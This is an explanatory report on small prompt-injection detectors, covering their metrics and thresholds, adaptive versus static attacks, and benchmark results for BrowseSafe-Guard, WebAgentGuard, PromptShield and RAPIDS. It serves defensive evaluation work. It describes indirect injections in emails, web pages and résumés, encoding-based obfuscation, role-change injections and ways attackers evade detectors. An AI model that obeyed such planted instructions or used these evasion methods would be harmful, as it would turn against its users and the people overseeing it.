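# Small prompt-injection classifiers: near-perfect test scores and failure under adaptive attack

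## What is a prompt-injection classifier, and how is it scored?

A prompt-injection classifier, also called a detector or guard model, is a machine-learning model that checks text before it reaches an AI system and estimates whether someone has planted instructions in it. Developers put these classifiers in front of email assistants, web-browsing agents and other products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many detectors are small, with between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and several teams report that theirs catch close to 100% of the injections in a test set. The significance of such a figure depends on what the team counted and how hard the attacker tried.

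### Injection and jailbreaking

In a prompt injection, text from an untrusted source makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise the morning's mail, which includes a stranger's message asking any assistant that reads it to write its summary in rhyme. If the summary comes back in rhyme, the injection has worked. This example is harmless, but *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes an email agent that can also send mail, which an attacker could use to send spam without the user's approval.

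The weakness comes from how applications assemble their input. The developer writes a prompt *p* ("summarise the following"), the application appends the outside data *d*, and the model receives both as a single string. Nothing in that string reliably separates the developer's instructions from the data.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, divide what a model reads into three parts: the operator's system prompt, the user's message, and data such as web pages, emails and tool results. An injection is direct if it appears in the user's message and indirect if it appears in the data. The bake-sale email contains an indirect injection, since the user never typed the request for rhyme.

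A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to get content that its makers trained it to refuse. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people keep confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. The two overlap, but neither contains the other, as Damianakis and Psounis point out. Someone who gets a translation tool to write computer code has broken only the operator's rules, so that is an injection but not a jailbreak. A forbidden request to a bare model with no system prompt may be a jailbreak, but it isn't an injection because there is no application to subvert. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish them by who attacks whom: in a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, and in an injection a third party works against the user. These definitions agree about indirect injection but disagree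 about direct injection, where the attacker is the user.

The distinction affects scores. Meta's detector PromptGuard 2 looks for explicit jailbreaking techniques anywhere in the input. The bake-sale email contains only a polite request for rhyme, so a high score on jailbreak phrasing is weak evidence that a detector would catch it.

### From text to a decision

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the standard setup for a detector. The detector computes a score for each piece of untrusted text, usually by converting a raw number *z* to a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). If the score reaches a threshold, the system blocks the text; otherwise it passes the text unchanged to the target model, which is the model the detector protects. A bake-sale email with a score of 0.83 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at a threshold of 0.9. In this setup,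 the detector keeps no memory between inputs and has no access to what the target model does afterwards.

There are three common ways to build one.

An encoder classifier uses a BERT-type model to read a whole passage and represent it as numbers, which a small layer on top turns into a score for each label. These classifiers are tiny by current standards. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of PromptGuard 2 with 86 million and 22 million parameters. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses a 184-million-parameter classifier from the security company ProtectAI as one of its baselines.

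A small language model with a classification head is a text-generating model modified so that its final layer outputs scores for labels instead of text. It reads the input once. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds one such classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, from the 0.8-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5. BrowseSafe-Guard produces one score per web page.

The third kind uses the language model as it is and has it write a verdict. The developer gives the model the suspect text along with a question or a policy, and the model answers in words or in a structured format. One example is IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, though it covers unsafe content in general.

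A language model takes longer to write a verdict than to give a score, because it generates text one token at a time. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, timed several designs on 250 short texts, half of them attacks from an online game about prompt injection. A 4-billion-parameter model with a decision head took 48 milliseconds per text. An 8-billion-parameter model took 454 milliseconds to write a verdict but only 74 when Delaunay read a score directly from the probabilities of its first output token, so most of the delay came from the writing, not the model's larger size. The gap is wider for guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 792 milliseconds for one such content-safety guard and 57 for its own, which doesn't write out its reasoning. Both guards have 8 billion parameters.

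A detector that writes out its verdict also carries a security risk, because it reads the attacker's text as part of its prompt and might obey it. *GuardNet* (2026), which presents a very small classifier that only outputs labels, argues that such a model is less exposed because it has no mechanism for following instructions. This seems right, but an attacker could still get past the classifier with an injection that receives a low score.

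Developers want small detectors mostly because a detector has to run on every page, email and tool result. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) compared guards on one graphics processor and found that a BERT classifier needed 12 milliseconds and under half a gigabyte of memory, against 141 milliseconds and 16 gigabytes for Llama Guard 2, a language-model guard. Timings from different papers are not directly comparable, since the hardware and the length of the texts differ. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their small detector at about $0.18 per 1,000 web pages, against $18.95 to $180.61 for frontier models doing the same job. A detector also requires no change to the target model. Jacob and colleagues call it "plug-and-play", in contrast to defences that retrain the target model, which is expensive and may be impossible for a developer who rents the model from another company.

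### Counting hits and false alarms

Most of the vocabulary of scoring comes out of one small table. Imagine a test of 1,000 inputs, half of them injections, in which a detector produces these results:

| | Flagged | Passed on | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Injections | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless texts | 10 | 490 | 500 |

Recall is the share of real injections that the detector flags: 475 of 500, or 95%. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 10 of 500, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are injections: 475 of 485, or 97.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

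F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here comes to 96.4%. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of the test set as well as on the detector. With fewer injections among the 1,000 inputs, both would fall even if recall and FPR stayed exactly where they are.

All four numbers describe the detector at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more injections but also raises more false alarms. Plotting recall against FPR at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic, often just AUC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen injection scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every injection above every harmless text gives 1.

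AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, but it can mislead badly for prompt-injection filters. A filter that wrongly blocks more than about 1% of ordinary traffic is a nuisance, so the useful part of the curve is where the false-positive rate (FPR) is below about 1%, which is only a hundredth of the curve's width. A detector that caught no attacks until its FPR reached 1%, and every attack beyond that point, would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

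On a private English test set of jailbreaks, Chennabasappa and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.987 for the first PromptGuard. Its recall at 1% FPR, the share of jailbreaks it caught when the threshold allowed one false alarm per hundred harmless texts, was only 21.2%. The 86-million-parameter version of PromptGuard 2 had a recall of 97.5% at the same FPR, even though its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.98. Choosing between them by AUROC would have favored the model that missed most of the jailbreaks at that false-alarm rate.

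Recall at a fixed FPR is therefore more informative than AUROC, and it can differ widely between detectors whose AUROCs are close. Jacob and colleagues trained six models of different sizes on the same data. At 1% FPR, a 184-million-parameter encoder caught 43.2% of injections and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 94.8%, although their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.998. Larger models did not always catch more; a 223-million-parameter model caught 70.7%, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama caught 67.3%. The best model's recall fell to 65.3% at 0.1% FPR and 47.5% at 0.05%.

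### Where to put the threshold

Many developers leave the threshold at 0.5, an arbitrary value. In Delaunay's test, a 0.8-billion-parameter model had a respectable AUROC of 0.933, yet at 0.5 it flagged only 12 of the 125 attacks, a recall of 9.6%. The 4-billion-parameter model from the same family flagged 88 and raised no false alarms. Its AUROC of 0.996 implies that nearly all of the 37 attacks it missed still scored higher than nearly all of the harmless texts, so a lower threshold would have caught most of them with few false alarms.

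Jacob and colleagues found the opposite problem when they ran the first PromptGuard on their own benchmark. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of injections with an FPR of 2.9%. To bring the FPR down to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, and recall dropped to 12.8%. They counted only the label "injection", and PromptGuard has a separate label for jailbreaks, which probably accounts for some of the misses. Meta had originally reported 71% recall at 1% FPR for this model. Including the 21.2% above, the same detector has three quite different values of this metric on three test sets.

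A good threshold also doesn't carry over from one trained copy of a classifier to the next. Shire and Kim trained one encoder five times, changing only the random seed, and each time picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on a validation set, which is data kept apart for such choices. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Tuning a threshold on the test data itself slightly inflates the result. Jacob and colleagues did this, and write that in retrospect they should have used the validation set.

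Some guards have no adjustable threshold. Shire and Kim left Llama Guard 3, a 1-billion-parameter safety model from Meta, out of their AUROC comparison because it gave them a label but no continuous score. An evaluator can report one recall and one FPR for such a guard, but can't measure its recall at a stricter setting.

### Evasion and successful attacks

So far "catching" an injection has meant classifying it correctly. The 25 injections that got through in the table achieved evasion: the detector classified them as harmless. Shire and Kim define success for the attacker in exactly this way and deliberately leave out what happens next. But a text that slips past the detector may still do nothing, because the target model ignores it, or because the attacker disguised the instruction so thoroughly that the target model cannot read it either. The attack succeeds end to end only if both things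 happen:

share of attacks that succeed = share that evade × share of those that the target model obeys.

If the target model obeys 10 of the 25, evasion stands at 5% and end-to-end success at 2%.

A model can recognise an injection and still follow it, so the two abilities have to be measured separately. Chen and colleagues had fifteen general-purpose models classify web pages that contained injections and, in a separate run, carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the injection, it had flagged the page when asked to classify it.

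Researchers usually report the end-to-end result as an attack success rate (ASR). The denominator needs checking because some researchers count attempts and others count tasks. If an attacker fails 63 times at one task and succeeds on the 64th try, the ASR is 1.6% per attempt but 100% per task.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks written without feedback from the defence being tested. The recall in the table and all the detector scores above come from static tests. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text in response to the particular defence, typically by trying a version, looking at the outcome and trying again. Running a well-known automated attack unchanged is not adaptive, and Nasr and colleagues criticise many evaluations for doing only that.

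A static test estimates how often a detector catches attacks like those in its collection. An adaptive test checks whether a determined person can find an attack that the detector misses. A detector with 99% recall on the static test may do well or badly on the adaptive one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, writes that defences against evasion need testing against strong adaptive attacks, and that researchers in this field have a history of publishing defences that worked against weak attackers but later failed against stronger ones.

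How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on access, and both NIST and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with full knowledge, also called white-box access, has the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how a change in the text would move the score. An attacker with access only to scores can submit texts and see, for example, that a change lowered the score from 0.83 to 0.79 and therefore helped. An attacker with access only to decisions learns whether a text passed, but not how close a blocked text came to passing.

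Full knowledge is a realistic assumption for PromptGuard 2, since Meta lets anyone download it. When a company runs a detector behind its own service, an attacker is more likely to see only scores or decisions, and the sender of the bake-sale email might see neither. Keeping a detector secret gives limited protection because, as NIST notes, attackers can build an evasive input on a model they have and transfer it to one they don't. Access to the target model is separate from access to the detector, so an attacker may have a full copy of the detector and still see only the final replies of the assistant behind it.

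## Which small models report near-perfect detection?

Two detectors from 2026, BrowseSafe-Guard and WebAgentGuard, each have an F1 score above 98% on at least one test. Both protect agents that browse the web and started as small general-purpose models from Alibaba's Qwen family. PromptShield, an older detector, and RAPIDS, which the job site Indeed built to screen résumés, score a few points lower. Every score below comes from a static test, and in most cases the team that trained the detector also built the test.

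### Training on pairs of pages

Web pages are full of harmless instructions in buttons, menus and help text, and a detector has to distinguish these from text meant to redirect an agent. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) found in *BrowseSafe* that detectors trained without harmless look-alikes memorised words common in attacks and then did poorly on realistic attacks.

Collecting attacked and harmless pages separately creates another problem. If most of the attacked pages were forum threads and most of the harmless ones were news articles, a detector could score well just by recognising forums. Chen and colleagues, a larger team that includes everyone from BrowseSafe, addressed this by pairing every attacked page with a control, a copy of the same page without the injection. Most of their 38,675 pairs are built around injections from live websites. They used 29,500 pairs for training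 and 9,175 for testing.

The two BrowseSafe-Guard detectors were trained starting from Qwen3.5-0.8B. One reads screenshots, and the other reads the page as text in any of three forms: its HTML, a Markdown version with light formatting, or the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers. For each training pair, the text detector reads a passage around the injection and the matching passage from the control.

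Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. For an attacked page x<sup>+</sup> and its control x<sup>−</sup>, the loss is

L = ½ [BCE(f(x<sup>+</sup>), 1) + BCE(f(x<sup>−</sup>), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x<sup>+</sup>) + f(x<sup>−</sup>)).

Here f(x) is the detector's raw score, before conversion to a value between 0 and 1. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label (1 for an attacked page, 0 for a harmless one). Softplus(u) is ln(1 + e<sup>u</sup>), which is close to zero when u is very negative and close to u when u is large. The part in square brackets trains the detector to label each individual page correctly. The final ranking term becomes small only when the attacked page's score exceeds its control's by well over the margin m. For the text detector,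 Chen and colleagues set m to 0.5 and the weight λ to 0.75.

Suppose that early in training the attacked version of a crowded shop page has a raw score of 2 and its control has a raw score of 1 (both numbers are invented). These scores convert to 0.88 and 0.73, so at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags both pages, and the control is a false alarm. Further training lowers the control's raw score to −1, which converts to 0.27.

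| Part of the loss | Scores 2 and 1 | Scores 2 and −1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy, attacked page | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Cross-entropy, control | 1.313 | 0.313 |
| Average of the two | 0.720 | 0.220 |
| Ranking term × 0.75 | 0.356 | 0.059 |
| Total loss | 1.076 | 0.279 |

The ranking term depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scoring all shop pages higher would raise both scores by the same amount and leave the term unchanged, so the detector can reduce it only by responding to the injection. However, recognising a shop page doesn't help reduce the cross-entropy terms either, because the pairing makes shop pages equally common with and without an injection. Chen and colleagues give no results for a detector trained on cross-entropy alone, so it's hard to tell how much the ranking term adds.

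To score a new page, the text detector splits it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score, so a single suspicious window is enough to flag a long page. Chen and colleagues fixed a separate threshold for each form of text before scoring the test pages, using pairs held out from the training data.

### BrowseSafe-Guard's scores

BrowseSafe-Guard has an F1 of 98.29% on HTML, with a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1.35%. It does worse on Markdown (F1 93.26%, FPR 7.40%) and accessibility trees (F1 92.98%, FPR 5.77%). The screenshot detector has an F1 of 93.32% and an FPR of 6.08%.

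Recall can be calculated from the published accuracy because half of the test pages contain an injection, which makes accuracy the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that pass. For HTML, accuracy is 98.30% and 1.35% of harmless pages are flagged, so recall is 2 × 98.30 − (100 − 1.35), or about 98.0%. The same calculation gives 93.8% for Markdown, 91.9% for accessibility trees and 92.8% for screenshots.

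An FPR of 7.40% is far above the roughly 1% that is tolerable on ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, which lowered the FPR to 0.83% on HTML, 0.88% on Markdown and 1.24% on accessibility trees. Detection on HTML barely suffered, with F1 at 98.19% and recall at about 97.2%. On Markdown and accessibility trees, F1 fell to 90.58% and 90.39%, which implies that recall was about 83.5% on each and the detector missed roughly one attacked page in six.

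The team checked that each injection appeared in every form of its page, so the difference isn't due to text lost in conversion. The difference matters in practice because many agents read a page as an accessibility tree or in some other converted form.

The team gave the same pages to sixteen general-purpose and specialised models, along with a written detection policy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with an F1 of about 91.5% in all three text forms. BrowseSafe-Guard has a higher F1 in all three, but GPT-6 Astra catches more attacks on Markdown and accessibility trees, where its recall, calculated from the published accuracy, is 96.7% and 96.1%. GPT-6 Astra's F1 is lower because it also flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged fewer harmless pages but missed more attacks, with an FPR below 5% and an F1 between 84% and 87%.

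This comparison favours the small detector, which was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test, while the large models were only given a prompt. The detector also had a tuned threshold, while nearly all of the others answered only yes or no, which left no threshold to tune. On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard's lead is much larger, at 14.62 points of F1, but the team tested only four prompted models there, and GPT-6 Astra was not one of them.

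The original BrowseSafe detector is larger than the models covered here, but it is a useful comparison because Zhang and colleagues openly reported its limits. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. According to Perplexity's model card, the detector reads raw HTML and answers with a single token, "yes" or "no". After training on 11,039 pages, it had a precision of 97.8%, a recall of 84.1% and an F1 of 90.4% on 3,680 test pages. The team aimed for an FPR of 1%, but the published balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that pass) implies about 1.7%. The best prompted model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 86.3%.

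Part of the improvement from 90.4% to 98.29%, with about a fortieth of the parameters, may come from a difference in the tests, because the two detectors faced different pages and Chen and colleagues didn't run the old detector on the new ones. Zhang and colleagues expected that most of the models they had tested would match or beat their detector after training on the same data. If they were right, the training data matters more than the choice of model.

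Chen and colleagues also retrained their older detector several times, each time leaving one kind of variation out of the training data and testing on it. F1 rose slightly on unseen websites, from 90.5% to 93.5%, but fell to 86.3% on unseen types of attack and to 78.8% on injections in unseen parts of the page. The detector had partly learned where injections tend to appear. BrowseSafe-Guard's training data covers 18 placements and 24 attack types, which should help, but Chen and colleagues have not repeated the experiment with it.

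### Reasoning before the verdict

In *WebAgentGuard*, a different group (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions both start from Qwen3-VL-Instruct, a family of models that read images as well as text. The detector receives the user's request, a screenshot of the page and the page's visible text. It runs alongside the agent, and if it flags the page, the system holds the agent's next action until the user approves it.

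All of the training pages are synthetic. GPT-5 wrote them on 164 topics in 230 design styles, along with a plausible user request for each page. To make the attacked versions, the team inserted instructions at random positions in the HTML. These instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks for language models.

Training had two stages. For 1,921 pages, the team gave GPT-5 the correct label and had it write reasoning that led to it. They discarded examples whose reasoning gave the answer away or whose final verdict was wrong. They then trained Qwen3-VL to reproduce the remaining texts token by token, using the standard language-modelling loss, which is minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the target texts.

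The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 3,454 pages, with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each page the model writes five answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it follows the required template and reaches the right verdict, and 0 otherwise. The quality of the reasoning in between earns nothing. GRPO then compares each answer with the other four:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

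If four answers are right and one is wrong, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one has −2, so training makes the right answers a little more likely and the wrong one much less likely. Two other terms limit the size of each update and keep the model close to where the first stage left it. If all five answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that page.

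When the team tried reinforcement learning without the first stage, the 8-billion-parameter model failed to follow the template, so its answers earned no reward and its accuracy stayed at 53.2%. The 4-billion-parameter model followed the template often enough to learn, and its accuracy rose from 58.2% to 91.0%.

On the team's own test of 500 attacked and 500 harmless pages, the finished 8-billion-parameter model had 99.20% accuracy, 98.40% recall and 100% precision. It missed eight attacked pages and raised no false alarms, while the smaller model missed 16 and raised two false alarms. Both models had already reached 99.20% accuracy after the first training stage. Reinforcement learning then left the larger model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the smaller one's to 98.20%.

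The test pages were made the same way as the training pages, with the same writer and the same source of injected instructions. GPT-4.1 caught only 49.8% of these injections, although it caught 80% or more on two of the three outside tests. This is probably because an everyday task in the middle of a web page is out of place but doesn't look malicious. WebAgentGuard had learned from about 2,600 attacked pages that such text counts as an injection, whereas GPT-4.1 had to infer what the team counted as one.

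The outside tests give a better idea of what the detector can do. In the first, the team added pop-up attacks to widely visited websites, following a published method called PopUp. The larger model had 91.13% accuracy, 90.18% recall and 91.31% precision, which works out to an FPR of about 8%, up from zero on the team's own pages. GPT-4.1 was almost as accurate, at 90.45%, and had no false alarms. The smaller model did much worse, with 70.55% recall, so the two sizes differed more here than on the in-domain test.

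Two other collections contain only attacked pages, so they can't measure an FPR, and a detector that flagged every page would have 100% recall on both. The larger model's recall was 87.58% on VPI-Bench, which tests attacks that an agent can see on the screen, and 93.71% on EIA, whose attacks try to extract private data from web agents. Reinforcement learning did raise recall on VPI-Bench, by 3.3 points for the larger model and one point for the smaller.

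In two of the errors that Chen, Cao and colleagues examined, the 8-billion-parameter model identified the injection early in its written reasoning but still judged the page harmless. They also tested whether a detector would obey instructions in the pages it reads, by adding a fixed instruction aimed at the detector to the attacked pages. In most cases this made detection easier. Recall on VPI-Bench rose to 100% for both model sizes, presumably because the added instruction was an obvious sign of attack. The exception was the larger model on EIA, where recall fell from 93.71% to 90.17% when the instruction was at the end of the page.

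The team also ran the detector in front of working agents on pages from VPI-Bench. Without the detector, attacks on one agent, built on Gemini 2.0 Pro, succeeded between 84.2% and 96.5% of the time on imitations of three popular websites. With the larger WebAgentGuard, none succeeded on any of the three. The attacks were fixed, however, and false alarms interrupted some harmless tasks.

### Lower false-alarm rates: PromptShield

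PromptShield (January 2025) measured recall at much lower FPRs than any of the work above. Its best version is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned on 20,000 texts, about half of them injections. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Their main idea was to train on two kinds of harmless text. One is input from applications, where a developer's prompt comes with outside data. The other is ordinary chat, which a detector would also have to read if a model provider ran it on all traffic. They treated chat as free of injections, reasoning that users rarely attack themselves. Adding chat to the training data greatly reduced false alarms on chat but lowered recall on application text, from 70.9% to 53.7% at the strictest threshold.

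The team tested on about 24,000 texts from datasets they had not used in training. Many injections open with an instruction to drop the previous task, and a detector could learn to spot only that instruction. The team therefore used ten wordings of it in the training data and eleven different ones in the test.

PromptShield's recall was 87.80% at an FPR of 0.5% but fell steeply at stricter settings, to 47.53% at 0.05%. That lowest figure is uncertain because an FPR of 0.05% means at most 12 false positives among the 24,000 test texts, so a few unusual texts could change it. A version trained on only 5,000 texts had slightly higher recall at 0.05% (50.74%) but lower recall at 1%. These results were still large improvements at the time. At an FPR of 1%, PromptShield caught 94.8% of injections, while the best earlier detector in the comparison caught 20.4%.

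BrowseSafe-Guard and WebAgentGuard have no published recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate. WebAgentGuard's test has too few harmless pages to measure it, since one false alarm among 500 pages is already a rate of 0.2%.

### Two detectors just below the size range

Job applicants sometimes hide instructions in a résumé to get an automated screening system to recommend them. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) describes Indeed's system for catching this, in which a small detector screens first and a large language model double-checks whatever it flags. The detector has about 0.6 billion parameters, slightly below this report's range. It began as Sentinel-v2, a general injection detector built on Qwen3.

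Without further training, Sentinel-v2 had a recall of only 2.09% on résumés. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports a higher but still low recall for it, 20.8% at an FPR of 1%, on the tool outputs of an agent benchmark. Indeed's team started with 737 injections found in real résumés, wrote about 40 more, and had GPT-4.1-mini expand these into 10,000. They inserted the results into real résumés and obfuscated many of them in various ways. They then fine-tuned the detector with LoRA on 10,803 résumés in less than an hour.

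On 4,501 held-out résumés, recall rose to 94.94% and F1 to 97.16%. The test was made harder by forms of obfuscation absent from the training data. One of them, a standard text encoding, cut recall on the simplest class of attack to 15.1%.

Augey and colleagues also tested the detector on 1,945 résumés from real applicants, 168 of which contained injections. Recall was 88.69% and F1 91.13%, with about ten false alarms among 1,777 harmless résumés. The 19 injections it missed were short and undisguised, unlike most of the synthetic examples, which were longer and more formulaic. A language-model classifier had already flagged the real injections, so the test leaves out any that both models would miss.

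The team set a lower threshold to catch 99% of the synthetic injections, which gave a false-positive rate of 2.80% on synthetic résumés and 3.52% on real ones. These rates are acceptable to Indeed because the large model reviews every flagged résumé. With GPT-5-mini as the large model, the small and large models together had a recall of about 98% on both tests.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports 99.9% recall for a 0.6-billion-parameter detector fine-tuned from Qwen3-0.6B, which missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian-language injections. This figure is hard to interpret because the test set contains no harmless texts and the team found that at least 27.1% of it overlaps with their training data. Recall on the same attacks in English was 88%.

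### The scores side by side

If near-perfect means an F1 of at least 98%, three results qualify: BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML, and the two sizes of WebAgentGuard on synthetic pages made by its own team. BrowseSafe-Guard's result is the most impressive, since most of its test injections came from real websites and its F1 hardly changed when the team pushed the FPR below 1%. RAPIDS falls just short on synthetic résumés. Most of the other results have an F1 or recall between 84% and 95%, but the smaller WebAgentGuard on pop-ups and PromptShield at very low FPRs score well below that. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's 99.9% can't count as near-perfect detection without an FPR.

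In the table, "≈" marks values calculated from other published figures.

| Detector | Size (parameters) | Training set | Test | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, text | 0.8 billion | 29,500 page pairs | HTML | ≈98.0% | 1.35% | 98.29% |
| | | | Markdown | ≈93.8% | 7.40% | 93.26% |
| | | | Accessibility tree | ≈91.9% | 5.77% | 92.98% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, images | 0.8 billion | 29,500 page pairs | Screenshots | ≈92.8% | 6.08% | 93.32% |
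| BrowseSafe (2025) | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 11,039 pages | Its own HTML pages | 84.1% | ≈1.7% | 90.4% |
| WebAgentGuard-8B | 8 billion | 5,375 synthetic pages | Its own synthetic pages | 98.40% | 0% | 99.19% |
| | | | PopUp | 90.18% | ≈8% | 90.74% |
| | | | VPI-Bench | 87.58% | no harmless pages | – |
| WebAgentGuard-4B | 4 billion | 5,375 synthetic pages | Its own synthetic pages | 96.80% | 0.4% | 98.17% |
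| | | | PopUp | 70.55% | ≈7% | 79.09% |
| PromptShield | 8 billion | 20,000 texts | Texts from other datasets | 94.80% | 1% | – |
| | | | Same texts, stricter threshold | 65.33% | 0.1% | – |
| RAPIDS, small detector only | 0.6 billion | 10,803 résumés | Synthetic injections | 94.94% | ≈0.5% | 97.16% |
| | | | Real injections | 88.69% | ≈0.6% | 91.13% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | Russian and English texts | Russian injections | 99.9% | no harmless texts | – |

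## Under what conditions were the high scores obtained?

BrowseSafe-Guard scored an F1 of 98.29% on a test whose injections came mostly from real websites, but the team found those injections with other detectors, and this affected which attacks the test included.

### From a million pages to 38,675 pairs

Chen and colleagues drew the candidates for BrowseSafe++, their collection of page pairs, from pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 1, 2025 and September 21, 2026. The agent already had two filters, a classifier based on a language model and a set of 25 regular expressions (search patterns for particular strings of text). The team took every page that the classifier had flagged, about 603,000 in all, and up to 3,000 a day of the pages that matched a pattern, for a total of 1,152,315 candidates. This method missed any injection that triggered neither filter.

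After removing duplicates, the team had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge twice whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. The team kept the 5.3% of pages that received at least four yes votes out of six. This process drops any injection that only one of the three models flags.

Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote the text around each injection to remove names and other private details, leaving the injection unchanged. The team made two versions of each rewritten page, one with the injection and a control without it, and converted both to Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. They kept a pair only if, in all three formats, the injection was still present and a model judged the control harmless. If a pair failed, they moved the injection to another part of the page and tried again, up to three times. The attacks from the older BrowseSafe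 collection went through the same vote and the later stages.

| Stage | Pages from live websites | Older BrowseSafe attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 1,152,315 | 7,297 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,092,957 | 7,297 |
| At least four of six votes | 58,036 | 7,297 |
| Surroundings rewritten | 48,092 | 6,854 |
| Converted and checked in every form | 33,561 | 6,503 |
| Final review | 32,187 | 6,488 |

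The two final figures add up to 38,675 pairs. The conversion stage alone removed 30% of the live-website pages that remained. An injection also had to appear in the screenshot, so some of these pages were probably removed because their injections were in parts that aren't displayed, such as HTML comments.

### The attacks and harmless pages that are missing

Of the 38,675 attacked pages, 37,095 (95.9%) are labeled "explicit" for how the injection is worded. Another 1,182 have indirect wording, and 398 are labeled "stealth", meaning the instructions are phrased like ordinary page text. Only 17 pages disguise the instruction with an encoding, and two of those are in the test set.

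Real attackers may simply be this blunt, or the selection process could have produced the same mix from a different population. If 80% of injections on the web were explicit, and the filters and votes together kept 90% of the explicit ones but only 15% of the rest (all three numbers are invented), then 72 explicit injections and 3 others would survive out of every 100, making the collection 96% explicit. The result would be the same if 96% of injections on the web were explicit and the selection process kept every kind equally often. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to search a random sample of pages that neither filter flagged. The sample would need to be enormous, because few of even the flagged pages passed the vote.

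Small groups like these hardly affect the overall score. If the test set has a proportional share of the stealth pages, they make up about 94 of its 9,175 attacked pages. BrowseSafe-Guard missed about 188 attacked pages on HTML, so it could have missed every stealth page and still had its published recall of 98%. Missing both encoded pages would have lowered its recall by 0.02 percentage points.

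The harmless half of the test was also filtered. The vote discarded about 1.03 million pages that had triggered the classifier or matched a pattern. Some may contain injections that the voting models missed, but most were presumably false alarms that would have been a demanding test for a new detector. The harmless pages in the test are instead attacked pages with the injection left out, limited to those that a model had already judged harmless. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate (FPR) of 1.35% is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on pages that the older filters wrongly flagged.

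Whether a model judges a control harmless depends on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 ran the checks at the conversion stage, apparently including the check that controls were harmless. When Chen and colleagues later gave the same model their written detection policy, it flagged 21% to 28% of the test controls.

GPT-5.5 was also both a voter and one of the models tested. Its recall, calculated from the published accuracy, was about 97% to 98% on attacked pages that it had helped select. Its vote may not have raised its recall much, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had no vote and reached about 98% on HTML.

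Most of the injections are also weak attacks. Chen and colleagues tried the original wording on seven agents, with 1,024 tasks each, and it achieved the attacker's goal in only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. Much of BrowseSafe-Guard's recall therefore comes from catching text that current agents would have ignored.

The mix of attacks changed during the year of collection. Chen and colleagues counted 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal by the end of 2025, and another 133 by September 2026. The share of injections that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Every injection has a date, so a team could train a detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones. BrowseSafe-Guard's published scores don't separate older attacks from newer ones.

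### What matched pairs fix

The pairing stops a detector from scoring well just by recognising the kind of page, as it can in most other tests. Both versions of a page also contain the same harmless instructions, so a detector that flags every instruction will flag the controls too.

This makes the false-positive rate more trustworthy than it would be with a separate set of easy harmless pages. It also means BrowseSafe-Guard must be responding to something about the injected text.

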